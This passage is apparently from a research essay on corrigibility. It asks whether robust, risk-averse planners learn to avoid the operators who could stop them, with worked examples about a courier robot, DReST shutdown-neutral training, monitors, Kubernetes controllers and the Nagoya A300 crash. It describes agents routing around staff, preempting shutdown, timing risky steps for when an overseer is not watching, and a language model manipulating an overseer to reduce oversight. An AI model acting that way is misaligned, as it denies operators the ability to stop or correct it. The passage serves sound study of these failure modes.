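A planner can also be cautious about its own knowledge. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised learning agent that can hand control to a mentor, such as a person. The agent gives a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It collects the most probable ones until their total probability passes a threshold $\beta$, and then looks for the policy with the best value under the worst model in that set:

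$$\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\beta}V^\pi_\nu.$$

The agent hands control to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do better than this pessimistic value. With a higher $\beta$, the agent also considers less likely models, which makes it more pessimistic.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the courier robot's score is its probability of arriving within 15 minutes. It gives 97% credence to a model in which the tunnel is always clear and 3% to one in which the tunnel is blocked. With $\beta=0.95$, the set contains only the first model, so the robot takes the tunnel. With $\beta=0.99$, the set contains both models, and the tunnel's worst score is zero. The desk route scores 0.90 in either model, so the robot goes past the desk, or lets the mentor drive if she is likely to do better than 0.90.

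Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, if its set of models meets certain conditions. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls towards zero.

Caution does lead to deference here, but the agent decides when to defer, and the rule doesn't require it to give up control when the mentor wants to take it. The protection also depends on what the mentor has done before. If she has driven the courier through the tunnel herself, a trip out of the staff's reach is no longer a new kind of event, so pessimism about new kinds of event gives the courier no reason to avoid another such trip.

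*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies caution to the objective instead. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants in the environments she had in mind, not as a complete statement of what she wants. In the main example, a designer writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt paths, without thinking of lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it can't tell from the written reward whether lava is harmless or disastrous.

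The planner draws a sample of reward functions $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that fit the evidence, and chooses the path $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\arg\max_\xi\min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each kind of terrain the path crosses. The robot goes round the lava.

This method would make the courier favour the kinds of place its designer had considered. If she had tested it only in corridors with staff nearby, the tunnel's bare rock floor might count as unfamiliar, and the robot would stay within reach of the staff. It would do so because of the floor, though, so a few test runs on rock would remove the effect unless $\phi$ also recorded whether anyone was near enough to stop the robot.

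### When a stop ends the game

An agent's attitude to risk can change because something may force it to stop. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies a gambler who chooses repeatedly among several slot machines, as in the standard "bandit" problem, but must quit when the budget runs out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting to show that the threat of forced termination can make an agent act as if it were risk-averse or risk-seeking, even though it only maximises expected reward.

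An invented game of ten rounds shows both effects. The agent starts with a budget of 3. In the first version, one option always earns 1 point, and the other wins 6 or loses 3 with equal probability. The gamble earns more on average, 1.5 points a round, but losing it in the first round uses up the budget and ends the game. Ten safe rounds earn 10 points, while opening with the gamble earns less than 9 on average, however well the agent plays afterwards. The agent should therefore start with the safe option.

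In the second version, the steady option loses 1 point a round. The gamble loses 3 points nine times in ten and wins 15 one time in ten, for an average loss of 1.2. If the game always ran for ten rounds, the steady option would be better. But with a budget of 3, the steady option ends the game after three rounds, for a total of −3. One gamble followed by steady play has an average total of −2.1, so the agent should gamble.

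The agent has the same objective in both versions, but careful play keeps it in the game only in the first. A system that can expect to keep running as long as it behaves is in the first position. If it expects its operators to shut it down soon whatever it does, it is in the second, and even a poor chance of escape may seem worth taking. This is also why Thornley and MacAskill want to give a misaligned AI something to lose.

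Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the person an agent works for may not face the same cutoff. An owner with a hundred courier robots could accept losing one for a better average, while each robot's planner treats running out of charge as final.

### A trap in the tunnel

The courier avoided the staff because the tunnel had no bad outcomes. Suppose that on 2% of trips, a tunnel door now jams behind the robot and traps it for 120 minutes because nobody is there to free it. The desk route is unchanged.

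| Criterion | Desk | Tunnel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 12 minutes | 15.4 minutes | Desk |
| CVaR over the worst fifth | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | Desk |
| Arrival within 15 minutes, at least 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Tunnel |
| Worst single outcome | 30 minutes | 133 minutes | Desk |

Both the CVaR planner and the worst-case planner now send the robot past the people who can stop it. Only the planner with a deadline still takes the tunnel, because its chance constraint doesn't depend on how late the failed trips are. The other two changed routes because the worst trips are now in the tunnel, not out of respect for the staff.

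If the door jams on 1% of trips instead of 2%, making the robot more cautious does not make it steadily more or steadily less likely to yield to its operators.

| Trips that the planner averages over | Desk | Tunnel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 12 | 14.2 | Desk |
| Worst fifth | 20 | 19 | Tunnel |
| Worst tenth | 30 | 25 | Tunnel |
| Worst twentieth | 30 | 37 | Desk |
| Worst hundredth | 30 | 133 | Desk |

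A planner with no risk aversion passes the staff, a moderately cautious one avoids them, and a very cautious one passes them again. Moderate caution gives most of its extra weight to the frequent 20-minute delays at the desk, but with more caution the rare trap outweighs those delays. If a designer saw the robot avoid the desk and made it slightly more cautious, by planning for the worst tenth of trips instead of the worst fifth, its route would not change. She would have to go down to about the worst fourteenth before the robot passed the desk again.

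The robot's choice of route also depends on how the designer scores an interruption. So far a staff stop has delayed the robot by 20 minutes, after which it carries on. Suppose the staff's stops, which affect 3% of desk trips, now cancel the delivery, and the planner counts a cancelled delivery as a trip of 200 minutes. The desk's CVaR over the worst fifth rises to 45.5 minutes. The tunnel's CVaR is only 25 minutes, even with the trap at its original 2%, so the robot goes back to avoiding the staff. In an emergency, operators most need to be able to end a job for good, and a planner that treats cancellation as a severe failure has the strongest reason to avoid being stopped in this way.

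### What the planner stands to lose

Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be averse to risks to its own resources, not to risks in the work it does for others. They compare it to a hedge fund trader who is careful with her own savings but whose bonus encourages her to take risks with the fund's money. The courier has no wealth and its planner is averse only to late deliveries, so its caution is about its work.

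Pay can connect the two. Suppose a CARA agent with $\alpha=0.01$ controls the courier and loses $1 for every minute a trip takes. The risky desk route is as bad for it as a certain loss of $12.19, and the original tunnel without the trap costs $13, so it goes past the desk. If it loses $10 a minute, the desk route is as bad as a certain loss of $149 and the tunnel costs $130. With the same $\alpha$, the agent now takes the tunnel and avoids the staff, because a delay puts more of its money at stake.

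Risk aversion makes no difference if the pay is all or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill note that when there are only two possible payments, any agent that wants more money will maximise its chance of the larger one. The original tunnel always gets the agent there within 15 minutes, so an agent paid only for meeting that deadline would take it, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking.

Their basic deal would avoid this. The AI receives its wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. If being stopped by staff doesn't reduce the wage, the AI has no financial reason to avoid the desk. But this works only if the AI plans around its wage, and the courier's planner optimizes for time.

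The deal also deters some kinds of resistance better than others. Open rebellion is a gamble with a large prize and a large chance of failure, so a small payment can dissuade an agent that dislikes gambles. Quiet avoidance, by contrast, can reduce risk. The tunnel adds a minute to the courier's average trip but avoids every delay, which lowers the variance of its trips. An AI that did understand its operators could use a slightly less convenient route or schedule to keep out of their way. Like the $10 theft, this could offer a small gain with little chance of punishment. Raising $\alpha$ makes rebellion less attractive to such an AI, but it can make these small, safe gains more attractive than honest cooperation. A rule that stopped the wage of any robot found off its assigned route might deter that AI. It would not affect the courier, whose model contains neither a wage nor anyone who could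 withhold it.

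## Can a plan be robust to faults and still easy to stop?

The courier robot avoids its staff because its planner treats a person in the way as another delay. According to the formal argument, protection against faults also works against operators wherever faults and operators affect the robot through the same channel. Some roboticists point out that people usually have a reason for pushing or holding a robot. They suggest that a robot that could work out the reason might withstand an accidental knock and still yield to a deliberate one.

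### A push as a message

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person worries that the mug will fall and break, so she pushes the arm down. Under a common method called *impedance control*, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way to her push but returns to the path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that her push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

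Their robot scores a path by its features, such as its height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. It doesn't know the weights that the person has in mind, so it estimates them. When she pushes, it bends its planned path in the direction of the push to get the path she seems to want. It then updates its estimate $\hat\theta$ with the rule

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1}=\hat\theta^{\,t}+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t)-\Phi(\xi_R^t)\big),$$

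where $\xi_R$ is the planned path, $\xi_H$ is the bent one, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the weight on height is zero, the planned path has a total height of 12 and the bent path has a total of 9. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new weight is 0.1 × (9 − 12) = −0.3. Height now counts against a path, so the robot plans a lower one and stays on it after she lets go.

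Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm started each task with the wrong objective, and they had to correct it so that it kept the cup upright, held it close to the table or kept it away from a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. With the learning robot, they used less force ($F(1,116)=86.29$) and spent less time pushing ($F=75.52$), and the arm did the tasks better ($F=21.85$), all with $p<0.0001$. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for impedance control, but they did not find it significantly more predictable.

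The study does not show that such a robot is easier to stop. The arm always carried the cup from a set start to a set goal, and its features covered only speed and one aspect of the path. A push could therefore change how the arm delivered the cup, but not whether it did. Bajcsy and colleagues also assume that every push is intentional and that the designer has already listed the relevant features.

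The same rule could bring the courier back to its staff if one of its features were "minutes within reach of staff". Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each minute of a trip and staff can reach it anywhere on the desk route. If $\alpha=0.01$, a 20-minute stop adds 0.2 points to the value of each minute within reach. After two stops, the robot loses 6 points on an ordinary desk trip and 18 on a delayed one, so the CVaR over the worst fifth of trips is 12. It still loses 13 points by taking the tunnel, so it returns to the desk route. After six stops, however, the robot gains 1.2 points and loses only 1 for each minute beside the desk, so it does best by standing there all day, even though staff stopped it only to inspect it.

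Later work tries to reduce such errors. Because people often push imprecisely, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey and Bajcsy, 2021) adjusts the method to limit unintended learning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together instead of each one alone. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with demonstrations and with people's choices between options, so the robot has more ways to learn what a push meant.

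### Teammates and disturbances

Karpas, Levine and colleagues make a similar complaint about *executives*, the programs that carry out a plan by choosing and timing its actions. In *Robust Execution of Plans for Human-Robot Teams* (2015), they write that many executives "often treat the human as a disturbance, rather than a teammate". Their own executive, Pike, has separate variables for the length of an action and for a person's choices. It guards against every length within stated bounds but adapts to the person's choices.

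In their example, a drone and a piloted helicopter search three places, A, B and C, for a missing vehicle. They have to search B together, and the pilot will wait there for at most two minutes. If she flies to B first, Pike sends the drone straight there too, because a detour through A could make it late. If she starts with C, the drone can visit A and B in either order. Pike therefore protects the plan against slow flights without restricting where the pilot goes.

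Suppose the pilot flies to C first and an unexpected storm delays the drone on its way to A. The drone can no longer reach B in time. Instead of halting, Pike asks the pilot whether she would wait up to four minutes. If she refuses, it keeps looking for other changes that would save the plan until she agrees to one or no options remain.

Pike shows that a plan can be robust to delays and still respond to people if the model represents delays and people's choices separately. But Karpas and colleagues assume a friendly teammate who never makes a choice that would cause the task to fail, and an operator who wants to end the search makes just such a choice. After a delay, she could refuse every proposal Pike makes, but nothing prompts Pike to ask her anything while the plan is on schedule.

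### How robustness tests score an obstructed robot

Several tests from 2026 reward a robot for finishing its original task after something goes wrong. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine disturbances to a simulated robot arm. One returns the object the arm is carrying to its starting position, and another moves the arm's joints. The goal never changes, and none of the nine is a request to stop. The original programs completed 58.68% of 801 cases. With methods for reusing parts of the program and for grasping an object again, they completed 77.65%. The figure rose to 81.90% when a language model could also write new code, though this version had extra steps.

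A person who doesn't want a robot to move an object might well put the object back where it was. In this benchmark, a robot that then left it alone would fail.

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong et al., 2026) places a simulated person in 168 kitchen scenes and counts any contact between her and the robot as failure. In 42 of the scenes, she changes the state of a fixture, for example by closing the fridge or turning off a tap. The robot is then supposed to restore the state it needs or adjust its plan. The score reflects the person's safety but not whether she wanted the fridge closed.

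*Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions that change during a task, so its benchmark tests some responses to a change of mind. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal state and then stops. The best model they ran directly succeeded on 50.5% of tasks in one simulator and 35.1% in another.

These benchmarks measure recovery from mishaps, and their simulated people don't object to the task, so persistence is usually the right response. A developer who chose robots by these scores would still favour the one that reopens the fridge. Adding scenes in which the robot should leave the fridge shut would show whether it can tell an objection from an accident.

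### Four remedies for the courier

Designers could also change the courier's scoring, its permitted routes or its hardware. The table compares four remedies by each route's CVaR, in minutes, over the worst fifth of trips. Both radio rows assume that the staff use the radio on 3% of trips on either route, and that the tunnel walls block its signal on 5% of trips.

| Remedy | Desk | Tunnel | Route taken | Can staff stop the robot on that route? |
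|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 | Tunnel | No |
| Leave staff stops out of the cost | 17 | 13 | Tunnel | No |
| Require that staff can halt the robot | 20 | Not allowed | Desk | Yes |
| Radio, robot continues without a signal | 20 | 16 | Tunnel | Yes, unless the signal fails |
| Radio, robot halts without a signal | 20 | 21 | Desk | Yes |

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal to add a correction to an agent's utility so that continuing and shutting down always have the same expected value. Writers on AI safety call this *indifference*. For the courier, a designer would label the staff's stops in the log and count a stopped trip as an ordinary 10-minute one. The planner then has no reason to avoid the staff. But faults still delay 7% of desk trips, which gives a CVaR of 17 minutes, so the robot takes the tunnel anyway. Leaving the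 stops out of the model, as in Holtman's counterfactual planning, gives the same figures.

A larger correction doesn't help, because a stopped trip counted as zero minutes would become one of the best trips, which CVaR ignores. In every hundred trips, the worst fifth would still consist of 7 delayed trips and 13 ordinary ones, with an average of 17 minutes. Reducing the faults would help, but someone would have to prevent more than half of them, since with the stops left out, the robot returns to the desk once faults affect fewer than 3% of trips there.

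**Requiring access.** A designer could instead allow only plans that an operator can halt within a set time $\tau$ at every step:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T_{\text{halt}}(s)\le\tau\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach}.$$

Here $T_{\text{halt}}(s)$ is the longest time it could take to halt the robot from state $s$. Suppose staff can reach the robot within two minutes anywhere on the desk route but cannot reach it in the tunnel. With $\tau=2$, the planner has to use the desk route, which raises the CVaR from 13 to 20 minutes but shortens the average trip by a minute.

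This constraint doesn't prevent preemption if it counts time only from when an operator decides to act. In the storeroom example, the operator needed four hours to notice the job and respond, and by then the robot had shredded the files. A designer could add a rule that delays any irreversible step for four hours. The robot would then shelve for four hours, shred for one and shelve for another five. At 0.05 faults an hour, its expected score falls from about 8.8 points to 7.4, but the operator has time to save the files.

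Faults could also carry the robot out of reach. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, use a definition for avoiding collisions that could help here. A set of states $\Omega$ is *robust controlled-invariant* if some policy keeps the system inside it whatever the people nearby do:

$$x_0\in\Omega\ \Rightarrow\ x_t\in\Omega\quad\text{for all } t>0 \text{ and every allowed human action}.$$

We can adapt this to the courier by letting $\Omega$ contain only states from which staff can halt the robot within two minutes, and by replacing the human actions with faults. If a spill could force the robot into an unstaffed side corridor, the stretch of the desk route just before the spill would be outside $\Omega$, unless the robot could wait there instead.

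The constraint also relies on accurate information about the staff. If the map shows a staffed desk but everyone is at lunch, the plan meets the constraint even though nobody can stop the robot.

TRIP, a method from Chen and colleagues, gives an idea of the hardware and time a separate stopping system needs. A language-model agent directs a robot and writes a short program, a *tripwire*, that checks for reasons to interrupt the robot. On a real robot arm, one graphics processor runs the arm's movements and a second runs the vision model that the tripwire uses. A check takes 0.24 seconds on average, while the agent takes 4.3 seconds to decide what to do, so the robot can halt long before the agent reaches a decision. The robot also halts if a check crashes, takes too long or returns an unreadable answer.

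A robot with a very cautious monitor gets little done. In the simulated kitchens, a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres avoided contact in 86.0% of episodes, but the robot completed only 16.1% of its tasks without touching her. When the agent could rewrite the rule as the situation changed, the robot avoided contact in 81.3% of episodes and completed 38.7% of its tasks without touching her.

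TRIP doesn't give the person the final say, because the agent decides what should trigger a halt and when to continue. Its protection also depends on which model writes the tripwires. On 40 of the scenes, the robot touched the person in 9 episodes with GPT-6.1-sol as the agent and in 17 with Claude Opus 5.5. An operator who needs a dependable stop would want a monitor that the agent cannot rewrite.

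The courier's route also depends on whether the robot continues or halts when it loses the signal. If it continues, the tunnel's CVaR is about 16 minutes, and the stop command doesn't get through on one tunnel trip in twenty. If it halts for 20 minutes each time the signal fails, the tunnel's CVaR rises to 21 minutes, so the planner chooses the desk to avoid that delay. But a designer who sees these halts as unreliability may tell the robot to continue when the signal fails, and the planner would then choose the tunnel again.

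### Planning around an override

Requiring access puts the operators into the planner's model, and a planner that represents interruptions may be able to reduce them. Hu and colleagues designed a self-driving car to do this and regard it as an improvement. Their car has a *shield*, an automatic safety filter that takes over when the planned action could lead to a collision. The shield often acts abruptly, for example by braking hard. A planner that doesn't account for this may keep choosing efficient actions that the shield then replaces with inefficient ones.

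Their method, shielding-aware robust planning (SHARP), includes the shield in the prediction. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+\ell_F(x_N)\Big],$$

where $x_k$ is the state of the two vehicles, $\ell$ is the cost of each step and $\ell_F$ is the cost of the final state. The action $u_k$ is the one that the car would carry out after the shield had checked it. The planner also estimates what the other driver intends, and updates the estimate as it watches her. It can therefore see that an attempt to overtake now would probably end in hard braking, and wait.

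Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulations that included highway overtaking and a junction, using 50 recorded human trajectories in each. They compared it with a planner that tried to avoid collisions but did not predict the shield. SHARP lowered the cost by at least 16% on average and triggered the shield less often. In one run, the car stayed behind a driver who was moving to the right-hand lane, then passed when there was room.

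This is good behaviour because the shield stays fully in force. It checks every action, and its guarantee holds for any planner, so the car can trigger it less often only by keeping out of dangerous situations. A human operator is different, since a plan can also make her less likely to see or reach the danger. If $H$ is a hazard that calls for a stop and $O$ is an override, then

$$\Pr(O)=\Pr(H)\Pr(O\mid H)+\Pr(\text{no }H)\Pr(O\mid \text{no }H).$$

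A plan that lowers $\Pr(H)$ makes the system safer. One that lowers $\Pr(O\mid H)$ avoids the operator.

Suppose the courier robot's parcels leak on 20 trips in a thousand. Staff at the desk notice and stop 18 of those trips, and they stop another 12 trips for routine checks. The designer could seal the parcels better, which would halve the leaks, or let the robot use the tunnel.

| Plan | Leaks per 1,000 trips | Staff stops | Leaks that nobody stops |
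|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| Desk, with better seals | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Tunnel | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The tunnel is best by number of stops but worst for undetected leaks. Hu and colleagues measure how often the shield takes over, which is a fair measure for an automatic shield that never misses its trigger. With human operators, a developer would also need to count the hazards that nobody stopped, which may be missing from the operators' own records.

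Information that helps such a planner can also work against an operator. A follow-up, *Active uncertainty reduction for safe and efficient interaction planning*, has the robot gather information while it acts, such as other people's goals, attention and willingness to cooperate. A planner that could estimate an operator's attention might delay a risky step until she was watching or, if its objective penalised interruptions, until she looked away.

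### No preference about when the run ends

The last approach aims for an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths but still prefers better results among runs of the same length. In practice, the agent first picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in the time available. Thornley and several collaborators have developed this idea since 2024, and Cullen and colleagues tested it on more advanced systems.

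In their small grid-shaped worlds, an agent collects coins before it shuts down and can press a button to delay the shutdown. Without the button it might have time to collect a coin worth 2, and with it a coin worth 4. The training reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays

$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

for a coin of value $c$. The fraction $c/m$ divides the coin's value by $m$, the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run start out equal. The other factor depends on previous runs in the same world. The current run is number $i$, there are $k$ possible lengths, and the agent has already chosen the current length $a$ times.

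Suppose $\lambda=0.9$, each run can be long or short, and the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts. On the third, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

The training produced this behaviour in worlds the agents had not seen. The researchers measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coins that an agent collected given its chosen length, and *neutrality*, how random its choice of length was.

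| System and training method | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced her oversight. The model chose to influence her 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST. That is a large drop, but 47% is about what choosing at random would produce. The option that preserved oversight offered more reward for its length of run, so an agent with the intended preferences should have chosen it much more often.

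The grid worlds leave nothing to chance, so they cannot show how a DReST agent would choose between a reliable plan and an unreliable one. For uncertain environments, the theory relies on a further condition called Neutrality+. Suppose plans $X$ and $Y$ could both end after any of the same finite set of run lengths $L$. The agent then chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_{l\in L}\big[U_l(X)-U_l(Y)\big]>0,$$

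where $U_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by making an early shutdown less likely.

The courier still takes the detour under this condition. Suppose a staff stop now ends the run, staff can very occasionally stop the robot in the tunnel too, and the robot scores 1 for arriving within 15 minutes. If someone stops it on the way, it scores 0 on either route. If nobody does, it arrives on time with probability 0.93 by the desk and 1.00 through the tunnel, so it takes the tunnel because of the carts. If staff could never stop it in the tunnel, the two routes would not allow the same run lengths, and Neutrality+ would not determine which to choose.

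Neutrality+ doesn't prevent preemption either. In the storeroom example, the robot could use the trailer and finish in 2 hours with a 0.90 probability of success, or work by hand and finish in 10 hours with a probability of 0.61. Suppose it scores 1 for a completed job, and its run may end after either 4 or 12 hours. Using the trailer has an expected score of 0.90 for each run length, a total of 1.80, while working by hand scores 0 for the short run and 0.61 for the long one. The possibility of an early shutdown gives the robot an even stronger reason to use the trailer, although using it does nothing to delay the shutdown.

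Both results follow from the definition. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents satisfy Neutrality+, but they plan to in environments that involve chance. A useful test would include a route with frequent faults where an overseer can interrupt the agent, and a safer route where she rarely can. An agent could be completely neutral about shutdown and still take the safer route every time.

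## Do faults and stop commands share a channel in real machines?

The formal argument requires faults and operators' commands to share a channel, and how often they do depends on what engineers build. Computer networks, airliners and driverless taxis all provide examples, but most of the systems involved do not plan. They follow a fixed rule or a feedback loop, which compares the actual state with the intended one and acts to reduce the difference. Such a loop can work against a person who tries to change the state, but it can't choose a route or a schedule that keeps her away. These examples are therefore better evidence about whether faults and commands share a channel than about how planners behave.

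### Programs that replace what someone removes

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that spread a computation across the idle machines. A worm consisted of segments, each on its own computer, and it had to survive the loss of a machine. Every segment regularly sent its status to the others. When one stopped sending for too long, the rest treated it as lost, and one of them queried other computers in turn and sent a copy of the program to the first that reported being idle.

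A segment went silent when its computer crashed or when someone restarted the computer to use it, and the worm replaced it in either case. Shoch and Hupp wanted this because users could always take back their machines while the computation carried on elsewhere. But it made a worm hard to end by restarting computers one at a time. Suppose a worm with three segments takes a minute to notice and replace a lost one. Someone who restarts one of its computers every two minutes never leaves it with fewer than two segments. She has to restart all three within a minute to end it.

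One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of computers crashed. They suspect that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each new machine loaded it and crashed, so the worm stayed incomplete and kept searching for more machines. Restarting a machine's usual memory test didn't help, because a computer running that test reports itself as idle, so the worm took it over again. Some of the computers were also in locked rooms.

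Shoch and Hupp had worried that this might happen and had built in another way to stop the worm. A separate control program sent a special packet that told every worm "to stop no matter what else it was doing". All worm activity ceased, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

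The stop packet needed a working network, but an operator trying to contain the worm might be tempted to cut the network. That could have produced a second worm. Shoch and Hupp explain that if someone disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment would treat the other as dead and find a new partner, so there would be two worms once the cable was reconnected.

Modern data centres use a similar principle. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines in units called *pods*. According to its official documentation page *ReplicationController*, a controller keeps a set number of pods running and replaces any that "fail, are deleted, or are terminated". The page describes an older interface, but that interface's successor, the ReplicaSet, also works towards a desired number of pods.

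In Kubernetes, crashes and deletions share a channel because the controller acts on the number of pods. It compares the current number with the desired number, which Kubernetes displays as "3 current / 3 desired". If an operator deletes a pod, the current number falls to 2 and the controller starts another pod, just as it would after a crash. According to the documentation, the controller does not distinguish between pods it deleted and pods that someone else deleted.

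To stop the program for good, the operator has to set the desired number of pods to zero. The standard command for deleting a controller does this first, waits for the pods to disappear and then removes the controller. Leaving the field blank doesn't work, because Kubernetes then defaults to one pod.

Some actions that look like ways to stop a program have other effects. If an operator deletes only the controller, its pods keep running, and a new controller with a matching label will adopt them. If she changes the label on a single pod, the controller stops managing it and starts a replacement, leaving one more pod than before. Both behaviours have legitimate uses, such as keeping a faulty pod available for inspection.

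Neither the worm nor the controller plans. Nothing in the controller prevents changes to its desired number of pods, and it scales to zero the same way it scales to three. An operator who knows which number to change can easily stop the pods.

### An autopilot that trimmed against its pilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, describes a conflict between the crew and the autopilot that began less than two minutes before the crash.

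An airliner's tail has two kinds of surface for raising and lowering the nose. The pilot's control wheel moves the elevators. The conflict came from the other surface, the horizontal stabiliser, which on this aircraft has about three times the area of the elevators. The two normally stay closely aligned. An engaged autopilot adjusts, or *trims*, the stabiliser to keep the aircraft on its intended path.

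Both wind and a pilot pushing on the wheel can move an aircraft off that path. On this A300, a push moved the elevators, but in the landing and go-around modes it did not disconnect the autopilot, which kept trimming the stabiliser towards its own path. The investigators don't compare the pilot's push to a gust. That comparison is an inference from the fact that the autopilot corrected the path regardless of what had disturbed it.

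Airbus let pilots overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators as protection against a faulty autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R* adds that the design assumed crews would not keep pushing for long while the automatic system was engaged.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain told him to push the nose down and continue to the runway.

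| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go-around lever. |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which enter go-around mode. The stabiliser begins to move towards nose-up. |
| 15, 29 and 34 | The voice recorder picks up what is probably the pilot's trim switch, which has no effect while an autopilot is engaged. |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots. The stabiliser is already fully nose-up. |
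| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling increases engine power, which raises the nose further. |
| 58 | The captain says he is taking over, then pushes the wheel fully forward. |
| 100 | The aircraft crashes. |

After disconnecting the autopilots, the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." His command had worked, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it, and the smaller elevators could not overcome it. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell. This resembles preemption because the stop took effect only after the machine had reached a state that was hard to reverse, although nothing in the autopilot had planned it.

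Crews had met the same conflict before. In 1985, the pilots of an A300 pushed down against an autopilot holding altitude, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. Over Helsinki in 1989, a captain triggered the go-around levers by mistake, and the nose rose to more than 35 degrees. Over Moscow in 1991, an A310 crew pushed against an autopilot flying a go-around until it changed mode and disconnected, leaving the stabiliser at an extreme setting. The aircraft went through four cycles of steep climb and descent while the crew believed the autopilot was still on.

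Airbus's remedy was to make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel. French regulators approved the first version in 1988, but it excluded go-around mode and the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin that extended the disconnection to go-arounds above 400 feet and classed the change as "Recommended".

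China Airlines judged the change not urgent and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None of its computers went for repair between the bulletin and the crash, so the aircraft flew without the modification. The Commission concludes that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state.

In August 1994, French regulators required the change within 24 months, and the FAA later gave American operators 60 days. The modified aircraft could still trim against its pilot below 400 feet in a go-around, as the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission points out. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB (1994), asked for a disconnection that works at any altitude and in any mode, and the Commission made a similar recommendation.

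Force on the wheel, unlike a change in the flight path, gives the autopilot evidence that a person is intervening. But a force threshold also excludes weak commands. AeroInside's *Air France B772 at Paris on Nov 16th 2011, continued to descend* describes a captain who began a go-around in a Boeing 777 at about 320 feet. He pushed the throttles forward and pulled back on the wheel, but he didn't pull hard enough to disconnect the autopilot, and the nose dropped slightly as the aircraft accelerated.

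The Nagoya crew had better channels for overriding the autopilot than the control wheel. A button disconnected the autopilot, and the manual trim wheel between the seats overrode its control of the stabiliser. The captain at Helsinki had used the trim wheel to recover. The Nagoya crew didn't realise how far the stabiliser had moved. Early in the A300-600's development, a warning sounded whenever the stabiliser moved, in manual or automatic flight. British regulators asked for less noise during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound entirely whenever the autopilot was in command.

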